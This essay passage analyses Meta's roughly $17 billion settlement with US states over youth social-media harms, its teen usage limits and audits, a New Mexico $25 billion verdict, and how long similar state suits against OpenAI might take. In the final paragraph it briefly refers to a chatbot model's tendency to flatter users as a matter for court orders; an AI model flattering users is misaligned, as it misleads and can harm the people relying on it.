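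The $18 billion refers to a national settlement that Meta and most other states announced on August 26, eight days into a federal trial in Oakland. The settlement provides for up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), or $17.1 billion, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Meta also paid $459 million that summer to resolve 46 states' cases. Adding that to the Illinois figure gives about $17.6 billion, which may be why many reports say $18 billion.

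Meta owes about 30% of the settlement money only if TikTok and YouTube accept matching restrictions and make their own payments, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). That leaves roughly $12 billion guaranteed, or $1.2 billion a year, compared with Meta's profit of about $60 billion in 2025.

The product terms may matter more. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must hide the number of likes from these users, ban cosmetic-surgery filters and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will check compliance for five years and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The terms still needed a court's approval when the states announced them.

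EPIC objects that many of these terms repeat state laws or features Meta already claimed to offer, and that teenagers will still get a personalized feed unless they or their parents switch it off. I think EPIC undervalues the change from a voluntary feature to a court order. Meta would be in contempt if it stopped following these terms, whereas Character Technologies could drop its limits on minors at any time.

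The settlement also accounts for the risk that a company restricted on its own may lose users to competitors. If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the overnight block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. OpenAI has made much the same argument for industry-wide rules.

In October, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a third sum, $25 billion, for deceiving people about privacy and content moderation on Facebook. The ruling bears on how much OpenAI might owe, though it doesn't concern the design of products for children. Jurors found nearly 44 million violations because, on some counts, they treated each false statement as deceiving all 2.1 million people in the state, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The maximum penalty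 would have been about $219 billion. The state's lawyers had argued that Meta would change only if the sum affected its share price, but its shares were up 2% after the ruling. Investors may expect an appeals court to cut the penalty.

Both child-safety cases were slow. New Mexico sued in December 2023, got a verdict 27 months later, and got the order on Meta's products five months after that. The national case took 34 months from complaint to settlement, after an investigation lasting several years. If the suits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October 2026 also take 34 months, they will end in August 2029. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for only 21 months after its release in May 2024. A court order about one model's tendency to flatter users could easily come after the model is gone, so the states would do better to ask for terms that apply to every later model, such as age checks and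 outside audits.
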